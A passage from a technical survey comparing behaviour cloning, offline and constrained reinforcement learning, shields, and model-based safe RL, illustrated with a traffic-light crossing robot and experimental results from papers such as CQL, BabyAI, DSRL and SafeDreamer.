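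Interactive imitation avoids the explosion because the learner goes to the states it needs and queries the noisy expert there. The number of rounds then grows only polynomially with the horizon. If the clean expert is deterministic and the noise is moderate and not too concentrated on one action, the number of rounds does not depend on the horizon. Sriraman and colleagues tested the idea on sums of 31 numbers modulo 7, with a teacher corrupted 20% of the time, and on school mathematics problems. In both, interactive training clearly beat cloning when the teacher was noisy. An oracle makes no slips, so its clone doesn't face this problem, but the problem can return if a person or a trained policy replaces the oracle.

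Continuous actions are a more serious difficulty for oracles. The horizon-free results depend on the clone choosing exactly the expert's action most of the time. This is reasonable with four possible moves, but a steering angle is a real number, so a clone's prediction will almost always be slightly off. The clone then disagrees with the expert at the first step, and the argument for the consistent clone gives no guarantee.

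Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that cloning can fail badly even on tasks that look easy. They consider smooth, deterministic experts and stable systems, in which the effect of a small push dies away exponentially fast. On some problems of this kind, the error of every smooth, deterministic clone in operation exceeds the error achievable on the expert's own states by a factor that grows exponentially with the horizon. The proof uses two systems, each with its own expert, and the learner cannot tell from the data which system it is in. Each expert stabilises its own system but destabilises the other. Doing nothing would be stable in both systems, but it would not imitate either expert.

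The result also covers offline reinforcement learning and any other method that learns from the expert's data without further interaction, so switching to rewards does not by itself avoid the problem. Knowing the dynamics does, at least in principle, and an oracle that runs in a simulator often comes with known dynamics. Simchowitz and colleagues also show that plain cloning works if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path. More complex policies can help too, such as diffusion policies, which generate actions by a randomised process, and action chunking, in which the policy commits to several actions at once. In simulations of one hard case, diffusion policies did better than plain cloning, and chunks of four or eight actions did better still. Over time, however, sending no control signal at all beat every learned policy. *Action Chunking and Exploratory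 Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) starts from Simchowitz and colleagues' negative result and studies two of the remedies. These results all concern worst cases. In Walker2d, which also has continuous actions, the horizon made little difference.

A common workaround is to divide the range of each action into bins, so that the clone again chooses from a finite list. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (Cao and Xie, 2026) shows that the rounding error then grows only polynomially with the horizon if the system is stable and the policy changes smoothly from state to state. Cao and Xie also warn that a learned grouping of actions can have a small rounding error on the expert's data and still lead to large losses, a problem to which plain bins are less prone.

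An expert that obeys a hard rule may not meet the smoothness condition. For example, an oracle that brakes fully at a fixed distance from a red light, and not at all one centimetre earlier, has a policy that jumps at the point where the rule applies. Cao and Xie propose adding a learned model of the system, which removes the need for a smooth policy and improves the bound.

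## Experiments that set cloning against reward on the same task

In theory, rewards add nothing to a log of flawless demonstrations. They should help when the log contains mistakes or when the agent starts from places the demonstrations rarely cover. Kumar and colleagues tested these predictions on small grids, then on simulated robots and Atari games. They gave the clone and the offline reinforcement learner datasets of equal size.

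The grids had 10 × 10 cells. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 1, stepping into lava meant no reward for the rest of the episode, and one move in ten went in a direction the agent had not chosen. The three layouts differed in how many critical states the agent had to pass. One had a single gap in a wall where a wrong move led into lava, another had three such gaps, and in the last every state was critical, as on a cliff path. Cloning did best on demonstrations from the best policy. When demonstrations from the same policy started from different cells, offline reinforcement learning did much better. It also pulled ahead as random behaviour replaced more of the data.

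### The same demonstrations, with and without tuning

For the larger tasks, the reward-based method was conservative Q-learning (CQL), a practical method related to the conservative learner in the theory. CQL estimates an action's total future reward, called its Q-value. The table shows percentage success rates over three training runs. In the maze tasks, a script walks a four-legged robot to a target. In the drawer tasks, a script makes a robot arm clear any obstruction, open a drawer and grasp the object inside, and the learner sees only camera images. People supplied the demonstrations for the hand tasks.

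| Task | Cloning | CQL, untuned | CQL, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 53.2 ± 8.7 | 20.8 ± 1.0 | 55.9 ± 3.2 |
| Large maze | 4.8 ± 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Medium maze, varied starts in the data | 55.2 ± 6.7 | 19.0 ± 5.2 | 67.0 ± 7.3 |
| Large maze, varied starts in the data | 1.3 ± 0.5 | 0 | 5.1 ± 6.9 |
| Drawer blocked by an object | 14.5 ± 1.8 | 12.3 ± 5.3 | 23.5 ± 6.0 |
| Drawer blocked by another drawer | 17.4 ± 3.1 | 20.0 ± 6.0 | 49.7 ± 5.4 |
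| Drawer not blocked | 33.2 ± 8.1 | 22.8 ± 5.3 | 51.9 ± 6.8 |
| Hand: hammer a nail | 71.0 ± 9.3 | 62.5 ± 39.0 | 78.1 ± 6.7 |
| Hand: open a door | 86.3 ± 6.5 | 70.3 ± 27.2 | 79.1 ± 4.7 |
| Hand: twirl a pen | 73.0 ± 9.1 | 64.0 ± 6.9 | 74.1 ± 6.1 |
| Hand: move a ball | 0 | 0 | 0 |

CQL had a higher average than cloning on eight of the eleven tasks with tuning, but a lower average on nine without it, so a researcher who skipped tuning would have concluded that cloning was better. Tuning raised CQL's success rate in the medium maze with varied starts by 48 points, while the largest gap in the table between tuned CQL and cloning is 32 points.

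Tuned CQL's lead is also less general than the averages suggest, because it exceeds the reported spread only on the three drawer tasks. In the large maze, cloning leads by more than the spread, though a 5% success rate has little practical use.

Kumar and colleagues tuned CQL without running the policy, by watching its Q-values during training. In the hand tasks the values kept falling, which they interpreted as overfitting, so they added dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. In the mazes and Atari games the values rose and levelled off. They interpreted this as underfitting and added a regulariser that lets the network use more of its capacity. For the clone, they reported the best checkpoint from the whole of training, and for the mazes they chose between two network sizes by running both. Somebody with only a log could not have made these choices, so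 the comparison favours cloning in that respect, although CQL had the benefit of extra regularisers.

The demonstrator in the seven Atari games was a trained agent, and both methods learned from a million transitions recorded at the end of its training. Tuned CQL had the higher average score on five games, including Asterix, where it scored 80 ± 21 against 41 ± 10 for cloning. Cloning had the higher average on Pong and Q\*bert. Tuning lowered CQL's average on Q\*bert and Enduro.

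### Adding failures to the data

Kumar and colleagues also trained CQL on data from a worse demonstrator. For the drawer tasks, they ran a noisy version of the script for 5,000 episodes and kept the failed episodes along with the successful ones, whereas the clone trained on 5,000 successful episodes from the better script. CQL succeeded in 85.7% ± 3.1 of attempts with the blocking object, 90.3% ± 2.3 with the blocking drawer and 92.4% ± 4.9 with no obstruction.

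Most of this gain came from the data. On the task with the blocking object, replacing cloning with tuned CQL on the same successful episodes added 9 points, and replacing those episodes with noisy ones added another 62. The comparison leaves out a clone trained on the noisy data, so it doesn't show whether CQL learned from the rewards which actions to avoid or whether either learner would have benefited from seeing the states just off the script's usual path.

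The Atari experiment did test a relative of cloning on noisy data. Half the transitions came from the end of the demonstrator's training and half from the beginning, when it played almost at random. This method used the rewards to improve on the cloned policy once, while CQL improved its policy repeatedly. CQL scored higher on five games, including Asterix (158 ± 38 to 30 ± 5), and again scored lower on Pong and Q\*bert. Repeated improvement helps most when good stretches of play are scattered across bad episodes and the learner has to join them.

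### How many demonstrations replace how many trials

A reinforcement learner that can run its own trials doesn't depend on what someone else recorded, but it has to run enough of them to learn the task. *BabyAI* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues, 2018) measured how many it needs in a grid world where an agent follows written instructions such as "put the blue key next to the green ball". The demonstrator is a hand-written bot that can suggest an action in any state of any level. It plans shortest paths and tracks the cells it has seen, so that it uses only information an explorer could have. But it receives each instruction already parsed, while the learner has to work out what the words mean.

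The table shows how many bot demonstrations a clone needed to complete 99% of missions, and how many episodes proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard model-free algorithm, needed to do the same. The ranges are 99% intervals, in thousands, and the ratios compare their midpoints.

| Level | Bot demonstrations | Reward episodes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the red ball among grey boxes | 8.4–12.4 | 15.9–17.4 | 1.6 |
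| Go to the red ball among mixed objects | 49.7–62.0 | 261–334 | 5.3 |
| Go to a named object | 149–193 | 903–1,114 | 5.9 |
| Pick up an object described by its location | 204–241 | 1,447–1,643 | 6.9 |
| Put one object next to another | 245–323 | 2,186–2,727 | 8.7 |
| Go to a named object in a nine-room maze | 341–409 | 816–1,964 | 3.7 |

A demonstration contains more information than a reward episode. On the third level the bot takes five steps on average, so a demonstration labels an average of five actions, whereas PPO gets a single number per episode, and only if it completes the mission. The counts also leave out computing time. A clone can go over the same demonstrations many times, while PPO made four passes over each batch of experience before collecting the next. If a person gives the demonstrations, their number is the right thing to minimise. With an oracle, a demonstration may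 take no more work to produce than a trial, and total computing time matters more.

When Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues used agents trained by PPO as demonstrators instead of the bot, the clone needed only 1,500 to 2,100 demonstrations on the first level and about half as many as with the bot on the third. They attribute this to the trained agent having the same network architecture as the clone. An oracle written by a programmer may compute things that are hard for the clone's network to represent, and the clone then needs more demonstrations. Cloning a PPO agent saves nothing overall on the first level, though, because training that agent first takes about 16,000 episodes.

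Choosing the demonstrations helped almost as much. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues trained an agent on 1,024 demonstrations, added bot demonstrations of missions it failed, and trained a new agent from scratch. They repeated this process, enlarging the dataset by 19% each time. On the first level, this cut the number of demonstrations needed to between 1,700 and 1,900. The method resembles DAgger but is simpler, because the bot demonstrates whole missions instead of labelling the states the agent reached.

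These figures are from 2018, and the ratios depend on the network. In *BabyAI 1.1* (2020), Hui, Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues made three minor changes to the architecture. Reinforcement learning then needed up to three times fewer episodes, a larger factor than the gap between the two methods on the easiest level. The changes also raised cloning's success rate on the hardest level, from 77% with a million demonstrations to 90.4%.

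### Safe episodes and lucky ones

None of these tasks has a cost separate from the reward. *Imitate the Good and Avoid the Bad* (Hoang, Mai and Varakantham, 2023) compared cloning with learning from trials in Safety Gym, where a simulated robot must reach goals, press buttons or push boxes while avoiding hazards. The limit on average cost was 18 per episode. The demonstrator was a policy trained by constrained reinforcement learning with a looser limit of 28, so that it would produce both high rewards and many violations.

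They sorted its episodes into two sets. A good episode kept its cost within 18 and earned at least a chosen reward, while a bad one exceeded the cost limit or earned too little. One clone imitated good behaviour only. A second clone also learned to avoid the bad set, by maximising

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{good}}\Big[\sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\Big] - (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{bad}}\Big[\sum_t \phi\big(\log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\big)\Big]$$

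The weight $\lambda$ balances the two sets. The function $\phi$ keeps the second term finite, because otherwise the learner could improve its score without limit by driving the probability of one bad action towards zero.

Their own method, SIM, trains a classifier to recognise state-action pairs from bad episodes and uses its output in place of a reward. The policy then learns by trial and error, and its new episodes are added to the good and bad sets during training.

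Hoang and colleagues plot the results of this comparison in two environments. In both, the plain clone earned the highest reward but broke the cost limit. The clone that was also trained to avoid bad episodes either earned little or was unsafe, while SIM earned high rewards within the limit. The comparison was uneven because SIM could keep collecting experience with its current policy and the clones could not.

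A clone of good episodes can break a limit that every one of those episodes respected, as the robot that ignores traffic lights shows. In a quarter of its episodes both lights happen to be green when it arrives, so the cost is zero. If we keep only these episodes, every recorded action is "forward", and the clone will run a red light in 75% of its own episodes. The filter selects episodes where the robot was lucky with the lights, and the clone can't reproduce that luck. Hazards in Safety Gym are also partly random, so the same problem may explain some of the violations there.

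Hoang and colleagues prove that a policy obeys the constraint if it never produces a bad episode and produces good ones in their original proportions. But they note that the dynamics of the environment may make such a policy impossible. The traffic lights make it impossible because the robot cannot choose their colours.

Learning from bad episodes has a different weakness. An episode in which the robot runs one red light contains about 49 other moves that the oracle would have made, and the second term of the formula makes all of them less likely. Good episodes make them more likely again, so the result depends heavily on $\lambda$. This could be why the second clone was sometimes unsafe and sometimes achieved little.

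### Cloning everything or only the safe part

*Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) made the same filter a standard baseline. Its benchmark, DSRL, holds more than 75,000 recorded episodes from 38 tasks in robot control, navigation and driving. The demonstrators were again policies trained by constrained reinforcement learning, with many different cost limits, so the episodes range from cautious to reckless. One clone trains on all the data and another only on episodes within the cost limit.

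The next table compares them with five other methods on the 23 tasks in the benchmark's main results. CDT, a constrained decision transformer, predicts the demonstrator's actions given a target reward and cost. The other four use value estimates or reweight the data to meet the constraint. Each pair of numbers gives the average reward, on a scale where the best recorded episode scores 1, and the average cost as a multiple of the limit.

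| Method | Tasks within the limit | Safety Gymnasium (15 tasks) | Bullet robots (5 tasks) | MetaDrive driving (3 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, all data | 6 of 23 | 0.34 / 2.30 | 0.57 / 3.35 | 0.49 / 2.09 |
| Cloning, safe episodes | 19 of 23 | 0.27 / 0.60 | 0.48 / 0.84 | 0.20 / 1.20 |
| CDT | 13 of 23 | 0.48 / 1.01 | 0.66 / 1.08 | 0.34 / 0.59 |
| CPQ | 11 of 23 | 0.36 / 3.15 | 0.17 / 1.03 | −0.06 / 0.05 |
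| BCQ-Lag | 7 of 23 | 0.41 / 2.88 | 0.70 / 3.70 | 0.51 / 1.01 |
| BEAR-Lag | 7 of 23 | 0.40 / 2.06 | 0.55 / 2.91 | 0.01 / 0.30 |
| COptiDICE | 7 of 23 | 0.23 / 1.54 | 0.44 / 2.86 | 0.55 / 2.22 |

Cloning the safe episodes met the limit on more tasks than any other method. Liu and colleagues judge CDT better than this clone on most tasks, but the task-by-task results support that only for the 13 tasks where CDT stayed within the limit. It earned more reward than the clone on 12 of them. CDT exceeded the limit on the other ten tasks, including all eight with goals or buttons.

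The three methods based on value estimates (CPQ, BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag) were sometimes too reckless and sometimes too cautious. CPQ incurred about ten times the permitted cost on one button task, and in the driving tasks it had almost no cost because it achieved almost nothing. Liu and colleagues attribute this to errors in the estimated costs. Small errors of this kind rarely matter in ordinary offline reinforcement learning, but here an estimate that is slightly too low removes the penalty for violations, and one that is too high stops the agent from acting.

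Filtering did not always help the clone. In one demanding driving task with sparse traffic, the clone trained only on safe episodes had 3.25 times the permitted cost, compared with 1.8 times for the clone trained on all the data. Chance or the small number of safe episodes could explain this. The published averages come from three training runs, with no measure of spread.

The clone trained on safe episodes gets less data than its competitors, and different data for each cost limit. To separate the effect of choosing safe episodes from the effect of using fewer, *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) adds clones trained on the same number of randomly chosen episodes, on fifteen DSRL tasks. It reports 95% intervals over five training runs for its main methods, but trains the clone of the full dataset only once. The original benchmark is still used, for example in *Boundary-to-Region Supervision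 for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which takes its tests from all 38 tasks.

The limits in these experiments are budgets, so an average cost of 0.60 times the limit would still fail a hard rule. With an oracle, there is also no need to choose between all the data and the safe part, because its actions keep every episode safe.

### Learning by reward first and cloning afterwards

Training can also use the two methods in turn. *Decoupled Behavioral Cloning for Scalable Inductive Generalization in RL from Specifications* (Subramanian, Roy and Bansal, 2026) studies families of tasks that change in regular steps, such as a robot arm moving a tower of blocks one block at a time. In every task, the agent must reach a goal and avoid certain regions on the way. The aim is to learn a formula that turns the policy for one task into the policy for the next, including for tasks outside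 the training set.

An earlier method, GenRL, fits this formula by running all the resulting policies and pooling their rewards. As the number of training tasks grows, the pooled rewards conflict and training becomes unstable. Subramanian and colleagues instead train a separate teacher for each task by reinforcement learning, then fit the formula to the teachers' recorded actions. They report 6.19 times better performance than GenRL on unseen tasks, and 3.04 times better than the closest of four other baselines.

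Part of this gain may come from other changes. The new method can train its teachers with any reinforcement learning algorithm, while GenRL works with only one. It also keeps neighbouring teachers similar, because two policies can both solve a task and still be too different for one formula to link them. Finally, it discards states where the teacher is unreliable. An oracle would make this last step unnecessary, since it is right even in states that a trained teacher rarely visited.

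### Language models under changed rules

For language models, behaviour cloning is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The model learns to reproduce reference answers token by token. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and is rewarded for correct ones. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) compared the two methods on GeneralPoints, an arithmetic card game, and V-IRL, a visual navigation task, and tested the models under written rules that differed from those in training. The models trained by reinforcement learning adapted to the new rules, while the fine-tuned models appeared to have memorised the old ones. The paper reports the same pattern for visual changes, and found that rewarding correct final answers also improved the model's recognition of what was in the images.

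The winning models went through supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, a step the paper found necessary to make their output format stable. The experiment therefore compared fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning with fine-tuning alone. It provides little evidence about models that start with reinforcement learning.

It is also unclear why rewards should help with a changed rule. Suppose the crossing robot receives a written note that names the colour for "stop", and in training the note always names red. A robot that reads the note and a robot that ignores it and stops at red will behave identically during training, so they will match the oracle equally well and collect the same reward. Neither cloning nor reward therefore favours the robot that reads. If reinforcement learning still produces more robots that read the note, the cause must be another feature of the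 training, such as which examples it emphasises or how far it moves the model from its original abilities.

*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) looks to the training data to explain why vision-language models generalise less well after supervised fine-tuning than after reinforcement learning, and filters the supervised examples to narrow the gap. It also cites earlier evidence that relatively small models can reason better after fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers than after reinforcement learning.

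Even when both methods start from the same problems, they don't give them equal weight. Suppose a model solves a problem with probability $p$, a correct answer earns 1, and the algorithm subtracts the average reward $p$ before each update, as many do. The average squared size of the remaining signal is

$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$$

This is 0.25 for a problem the model solves half the time and about 0.01 for one it solves once in a hundred attempts. Reinforcement learning therefore learns little from problems that are far too hard or already easy, whereas supervised fine-tuning trains on every reference answer. Filtering the supervised data can reproduce part of this selection.

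The dispute is therefore more about what causes the difference than whether it exists. The 2025 result is good evidence that fine-tuning on one fixed set of answers can fail when a rule changes, but weaker evidence that cloning must fail, because the rule could be varied in the supervised data. If the notes in the robot's demonstrations named different colours and the oracle obeyed each one, a robot that ignored the note would no longer match the data.

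### When the crossing robot should switch methods

An oracle for the current streets is a good reason to start the robot's training with cloning, and to add demonstrations of the situations it gets wrong, as in BabyAI.

Offline reinforcement learning becomes more attractive if the log also contains violations and their penalties. Judging by the drawer tasks, changing the data could matter more than changing the algorithm, and the algorithm will still need careful tuning. Unfamiliar starting columns are a weaker reason to switch, since the oracle can provide more demonstrations that start there.

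If the log comes from a careless driver instead of the oracle, a robot that clones all of it learns to drive carelessly. Cloning only the safe episodes works to the extent that the driver's choices made them safe, but it fails where the lights just happened to be green. In those cases, the robot needs either labels for individual actions or trials of its own.

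## Reinforcement learning under rules, with and without a model of the environment

The task reward alone favours driving through red lights, so a robot that learns from its own trials needs another incentive to stop. Programmers usually subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for each violation, let an algorithm adjust the penalty during training, or remove the forbidden action from the robot's options. All three methods require a rule that is already written down. Without one, programmers first have to obtain it through constraint inference.

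### The price of a red light

With a fixed penalty $\kappa$, the learner maximises $r(s,a) - \kappa\,c(s,a)$ instead of the reward alone. Any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can do this, since the penalised reward is still a single number.

To see how large $\kappa$ must be, divide the rewards of the crossing task by 100, so that reaching the goal earns 1 and every step costs 0.01. Waiting at a red light then costs the robot 0.01. If the simulator records a violation with probability $q$, running the light costs $\kappa q$ on average, so obeying pays only if

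$$\kappa\,q > 0.01$$

Any penalty above 0.01 is enough when the simulator records every violation, but the penalty must exceed 0.1 if it records only one in ten. A simulator that tracks the colour of every light should not miss any violations, but a camera or a human reviewer on a real road will miss some.

Poor detection also slows learning. If one violation in ten is recorded, there is a 35% chance that the robot's first ten violations all go unrecorded. Until it receives its first penalty, its rewards give no sign that running red lights is penalized.

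A very large penalty makes exploration harder. Crossing the roads while obeying the lights earns 0.49 per episode on average, while standing still until the cutoff earns −0.6. But a few heavy penalties can keep the robot away from the roads before it learns that crossing is better.

### A penalty that adjusts itself

A Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ is a penalty that an algorithm raises while the cost is over its limit and lowers while the cost is under it. Let $J_R(\pi)$ be the average reward per episode, $J_C(\pi)$ the average cost and $d$ the limit. The constrained problem becomes

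$$\max_\pi\ \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big)$$

Training alternates between two steps. The first improves the policy with $\lambda$ as the current penalty. The second measures the average cost $\hat J_C$ over recent episodes and updates the multiplier with a step size $\eta$:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\hat J_C - d)\big)$$

Suppose $\eta$ is 0.002, $\lambda$ starts at zero and the robot always adopts the best policy for the current $\lambda$. At first it runs every red light, at an average cost of 1 per episode. The cost limit is zero, so $\lambda$ rises by 0.002 per update and passes 0.01 at the sixth update, after which the robot obeys. $\lambda$ never falls, because the cost cannot go below the limit of zero.

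With a limit of 0.1, the robot alternates between obeying the rule and breaking it. While it obeys, its cost is under the limit, so $\lambda$ shrinks by 0.0002 per round until running red lights again earns more than obeying, even after the penalty. One round of violations then raises $\lambda$ by 0.0018. The robot therefore obeys for nine rounds and runs every red light in the tenth, which meets the limit exactly on average. Whether the final policy obeys the rule depends on when training stops. Real training changes the policy gradually, which makes the cycle less distinct, but the cycle is still a good reason to test the final policy instead of trusting an average over training.

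The multiplier doesn't solve the detection problem either. If the simulator records one violation in ten, the robot that ignores the lights has a measured cost of 0.1 per episode. Under a limit of 0.1, it appears to comply, and the multiplier never rises. Under a limit of zero, the multiplier eventually reaches the 0.1 it needs, but it must rise ten times as far at a tenth of the speed, so it takes about 500 updates instead of five.

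### A robot that turned too much

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Robotics via Scenario-Based Programming* (Corsi, Yerushalmi and colleagues, 2022) used multipliers to add written rules to PPO, the model-free algorithm from the BabyAI comparison. The robot, a small wheeled Turtlebot, had to reach a target without a map, using seven distance readings and the target's direction and distance. It could move forward, turn left or turn right. Robots trained with PPO alone often reached the target but wasted time on the way, so the researchers wrote three rules: no turning back and forth on the spot, no turn of more than 180 degrees, and no turning when the way to the target is clear.

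Each rule was a short program that tracked the robot's actions and forbade some of them, depending on what had happened before. During training the robot could still choose a forbidden action, but each one added 1 to that rule's cost. Each cost had its own limit and multiplier.

The plain multiplier method reduced violations but failed to reach a high success rate. Corsi and colleagues found that the multipliers could grow so quickly early in training that the robot learned to avoid violations and little else. So they started the multipliers at zero and updated them only while the robot had succeeded in more than 60% of its last 100 episodes. They also capped the sum of the multipliers at one half and gave the rest of the weight to the reward. The cap keeps the robot working on the task, but it also means that the penalty for each violation can never exceed one unit of reward, however often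 the robot breaks the rule.

With this method, about 95% of episodes ended at the target without a collision, compared with about 87% for PPO without the rules. The averages cover more than 100 training runs per method. Robots trained without the rules showed the three unwanted behaviours about 13, 3 and 17 times per episode, while those trained with the rules almost never showed them. However, the paper also mentions agents trained on the plain reward that reached about 95% success, so the rules may have made good training runs more common without raising the best result a run can achieve.

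Corsi and colleagues then used a verification program, which searches all possible inputs to a network for one that makes it break a rule. They checked 60 networks from each method, all with a success rate above 85%. The table shows, for each rule, how many networks the program found could break it, how many it proved never could, and how many it could not decide within its time and memory limits.

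| Rule | PPO: breaks / proven / undecided | PPO with rules: breaks / proven / undecided |
|---|---|---|
| No turning back and forth | 60 / 0 / 0 | 22 / 38 / 0 |
| No turn over 180 degrees | 51 / 0 / 9 | 0 / 41 / 19 |
| No turning when the way is clear | 60 / 0 / 0 | 9 / 34 / 17 |

More than a third of the networks trained with the rules could still turn back and forth in some situation, even though they almost never did so in the simulator. Such violations would be acceptable for rules against wasting time, as all three rules here are, but not for a rule against running red lights.

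### Taking the forbidden action away

A shield checks each action before the agent carries it out and replaces any that would break the rule. For the crossing robot, the shield is the oracle's if-statement, which makes the robot wait if its chosen step would enter a crossing while the light is red. The robot then obeys from its first episode, whatever its network has learned, so a shield can reduce risk during training as well as afterwards. *Cautious Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints* (Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening, 2020) points out that most methods for safe reinforcement learning reduce the risk from the trained agent but don't protect anyone while it trains.

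In *Faster and Safer Training by Embedding High-Level Knowledge into Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2019) used a grid with traps to test a rule that was always active. The rule forbade the agent from stepping into a neighbouring trap. The reward was −1 for each move, 100 for reaching the goal and −600 for entering a trap. The learner was a deep Q-network (DQN), a model-free method in which a network estimates the Q-value of each action and the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate. The agent never entered a trap during training.

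*Don't do it* (Nikonova, Xue and Renz, 2022) compared a plain DQN with two versions that used written safety rules. One checked only the agent's random exploratory actions, and the other checked every action. The agents played four Atari games and Crossroad, in which the agent crosses a road with seven cars. The table gives the highest reward each agent reached within 25,000 episodes.

| Game | DQN | Rules on random actions | Rules on all actions |
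|---|---|---|---|
| Crossroad | −0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Freeway | 27.3 | 28.9 | 30.5 |
| Frostbite | 358 | 490 | 470 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,780 | 3,558 | 3,820 |
| Space Invaders | 1,155 | 1,470 | 1,670 |

The rules raised the score in every game and reduced deaths during training. In Crossroad, Nikonova and colleagues also tried replacing the rules with a penalty for collisions, but the agent did no better than a DQN without the penalty. This is weak evidence against penalties in general, because a collision already ended the game and the agent's chance of winning. The games were also chosen so that safe play leads to a good score, whereas the crossing robot loses a step at every red light it obeys.

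The rules did not prevent every death because they covered only the next step, and an agent can reach a position where every remaining action is fatal. Nikonova and colleagues suggest that avoiding such positions may require a model of the environment. The crossing robot doesn't need one, because it can always wait. A car with a long braking distance needs one to predict where it will stop, so that its shield can intervene while the red light is still far away.

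Building such a shield can require a model of the whole environment. Hasanbeig and colleagues require less. Their agent starts with limited knowledge of how it moves and can recognise danger only nearby. It avoids actions that it predicts might lead to an unsafe state. As it observes the effects of its actions, its predictions improve and it allows itself a wider range of actions. They compare the agent to a trainee helicopter pilot who at first lifts off only slightly and lands again at once.

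A shield can also hide what the network has failed to learn. If it replaces "forward" with "wait" at every red light, the robot never records the consequence of driving on, so its data has the same gap as the oracle's log. The network may go on rating "forward" highly at red lights, and nobody will notice until somebody removes the shield. The safest approach is to treat the shield as part of the deployed agent and to test the network without it in a simulator.

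### Breaking the rule only in a model

Without a shield, the agents in these experiments had to break a rule to learn the penalty. A model-based agent can predict the penalty instead. If the robot has the true transition function and the cost function, it can calculate that "forward" at a red light has a cost of 1 without trying it. A driving simulator used to train a policy by reward is a model in this sense, and all the violations in training happen in the simulator.

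If nobody can supply a model, the agent can learn one from experience. It may then need only a few real violations to learn to obey the rules, because it can practise the same situation many times in the model. These simulated steps still take computation, so a fair comparison has to count them.

*SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) combines a learned world model with a multiplier. The model compresses each observation, such as a camera image, into a short code. It then uses the current code and the action to predict the next code, the reward and the cost. Two other networks, called critics, estimate the reward and cost after the prediction ends.

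One version of SafeDreamer plans before every action. It samples many sequences of actions, partly at random and partly from a learned policy, and runs each in the world model. If enough sequences stay under the cost limit, it keeps the safe ones with the highest predicted reward. If too few do, it keeps the sequences with the lowest predicted cost. It then samples new sequences close to those it kept, repeats this several times and takes the first action of the result. A second version ranks the safe sequences by reward minus $\lambda$ times cost, to account for risks beyond the end of the plan. Planning at every step takes time, so a third version trains a policy on imagined episodes of 15 steps and acts without planning.

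Huang and colleagues used a model mainly because, they write, existing multiplier methods often break a limit that is close to zero, or keep it and fail at the task. They blame inaccurate critics for the poor results of model-free versions. They report that SafeDreamer achieves nearly zero cost on Safety-Gymnasium, both from camera images and from simpler sensor readings, and outperforms the model-free and model-based methods they compared it with.

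A result of "nearly zero" does not satisfy a hard rule. With SafeDreamer, the agent also still commits some real violations, because the world model learns from the agent's past experience and the multiplier depends on the cost of episodes in the real environment (here, the benchmark's simulator). The agent has to run into some hazards before it can predict them. When the rule is already written in code, as in the oracle, the program can apply it to each predicted state, and only the predictions have to be learned.

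### When the model misses the light

A learned model's predictions can be wrong in the situations where the rule applies. A traffic light takes up few pixels in a camera image, so a model that compresses the image may lose the light's colour with hardly any effect on its average prediction error. The model then predicts a cost of 0.5 for entering any crossing, which is correct on average, but it predicts the same cost even after the robot has waited for the light to change.

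In this model, driving straight through earns 0.5 per episode at an expected cost of 1, and standing still earns −0.6 at no cost. The robot therefore drives through every light if $\lambda$ is below 1.1 and never crosses a road if $\lambda$ is above 1.1. No value of $\lambda$ makes it stop at red and go at green, because the model no longer represents the difference between them, and more training in the model can't restore it.

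A planner with a short horizon can also miss such a state. Huang and colleagues note that these planners can choose solutions that turn out to be unsafe later, and the critics are meant to account for what happens beyond the horizon. Because critics also make errors, SafeDreamer has a second estimate that doesn't use the cost critic. It multiplies the average cost per step within the plan by the length of the episode. For the crossing robot, a 15-step plan that runs one red light counts as 3.4 violations in a 51-step episode, and a plan that ends just before the road counts as zero. The robot that ignores the lights commits one violation per episode on average.

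We can test for such errors by comparing the predicted cost with the true cost only in rule-critical states. The error over all states is a poor test because rule-critical states are rare.

### Rules as hints

Rules can also serve as hints about which actions are probably worth taking. A wrong hint only wastes time, so these rules need not be exact, and the agent can rely on them less as it learns. Zhang and colleagues used such rules in three simple games, where the rules overrode the DQN's choice with a probability that shrank during training. The agents reached a given score in 8% to 32% less time.

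Veronese, Farinelli and Meli (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Neurosymbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning*, took their hints from rules that earlier systems had learned in small versions of a task. In DoorKey, an agent has to find a key of the right colour, open a door and reach a goal. One of the rules, in the notation used for inductive logic programming, is:

```
pickup(X) :- key(X), samecolor(X, Y), door(Y), notcarrying.
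```

The method changes a DQN in two places. When the agent explores, the method gives each action the rules suggest a weight of $\rho$ and every other action a weight of $1-\rho$. With five actions, one suggestion and $\rho = 0.8$, the agent takes the suggested action half the time instead of a fifth of the time. When the agent follows its estimates, the method multiplies each Q-value by a factor that is larger for suggested actions. Both effects weaken as training goes on.

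The rules came from a 5 × 5 grid with one key. In 8 × 8 grids with two or four keys, the agent with hints earned more than twice the average return of a plain DQN, and checking the rules added at most 5% to the training time. No method did well in a 16 × 16 grid with four keys. Performance was worse when $\rho$ was 0.5 or lower, or close to 1. At 0.5, the formula gives all actions the same weight, so the hints have no effect. Close to 1, the agent relies too heavily on rules learned in a simpler task.

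The sign of the Q-values would matter in the crossing task. Multiplying a Q-value by a larger factor favours an action only if the value is positive. This works in DoorKey, which has no negative rewards. In a task that penalises every step, however, Q-values can be negative, and the same factor would then make the agent less likely to choose the suggested action.

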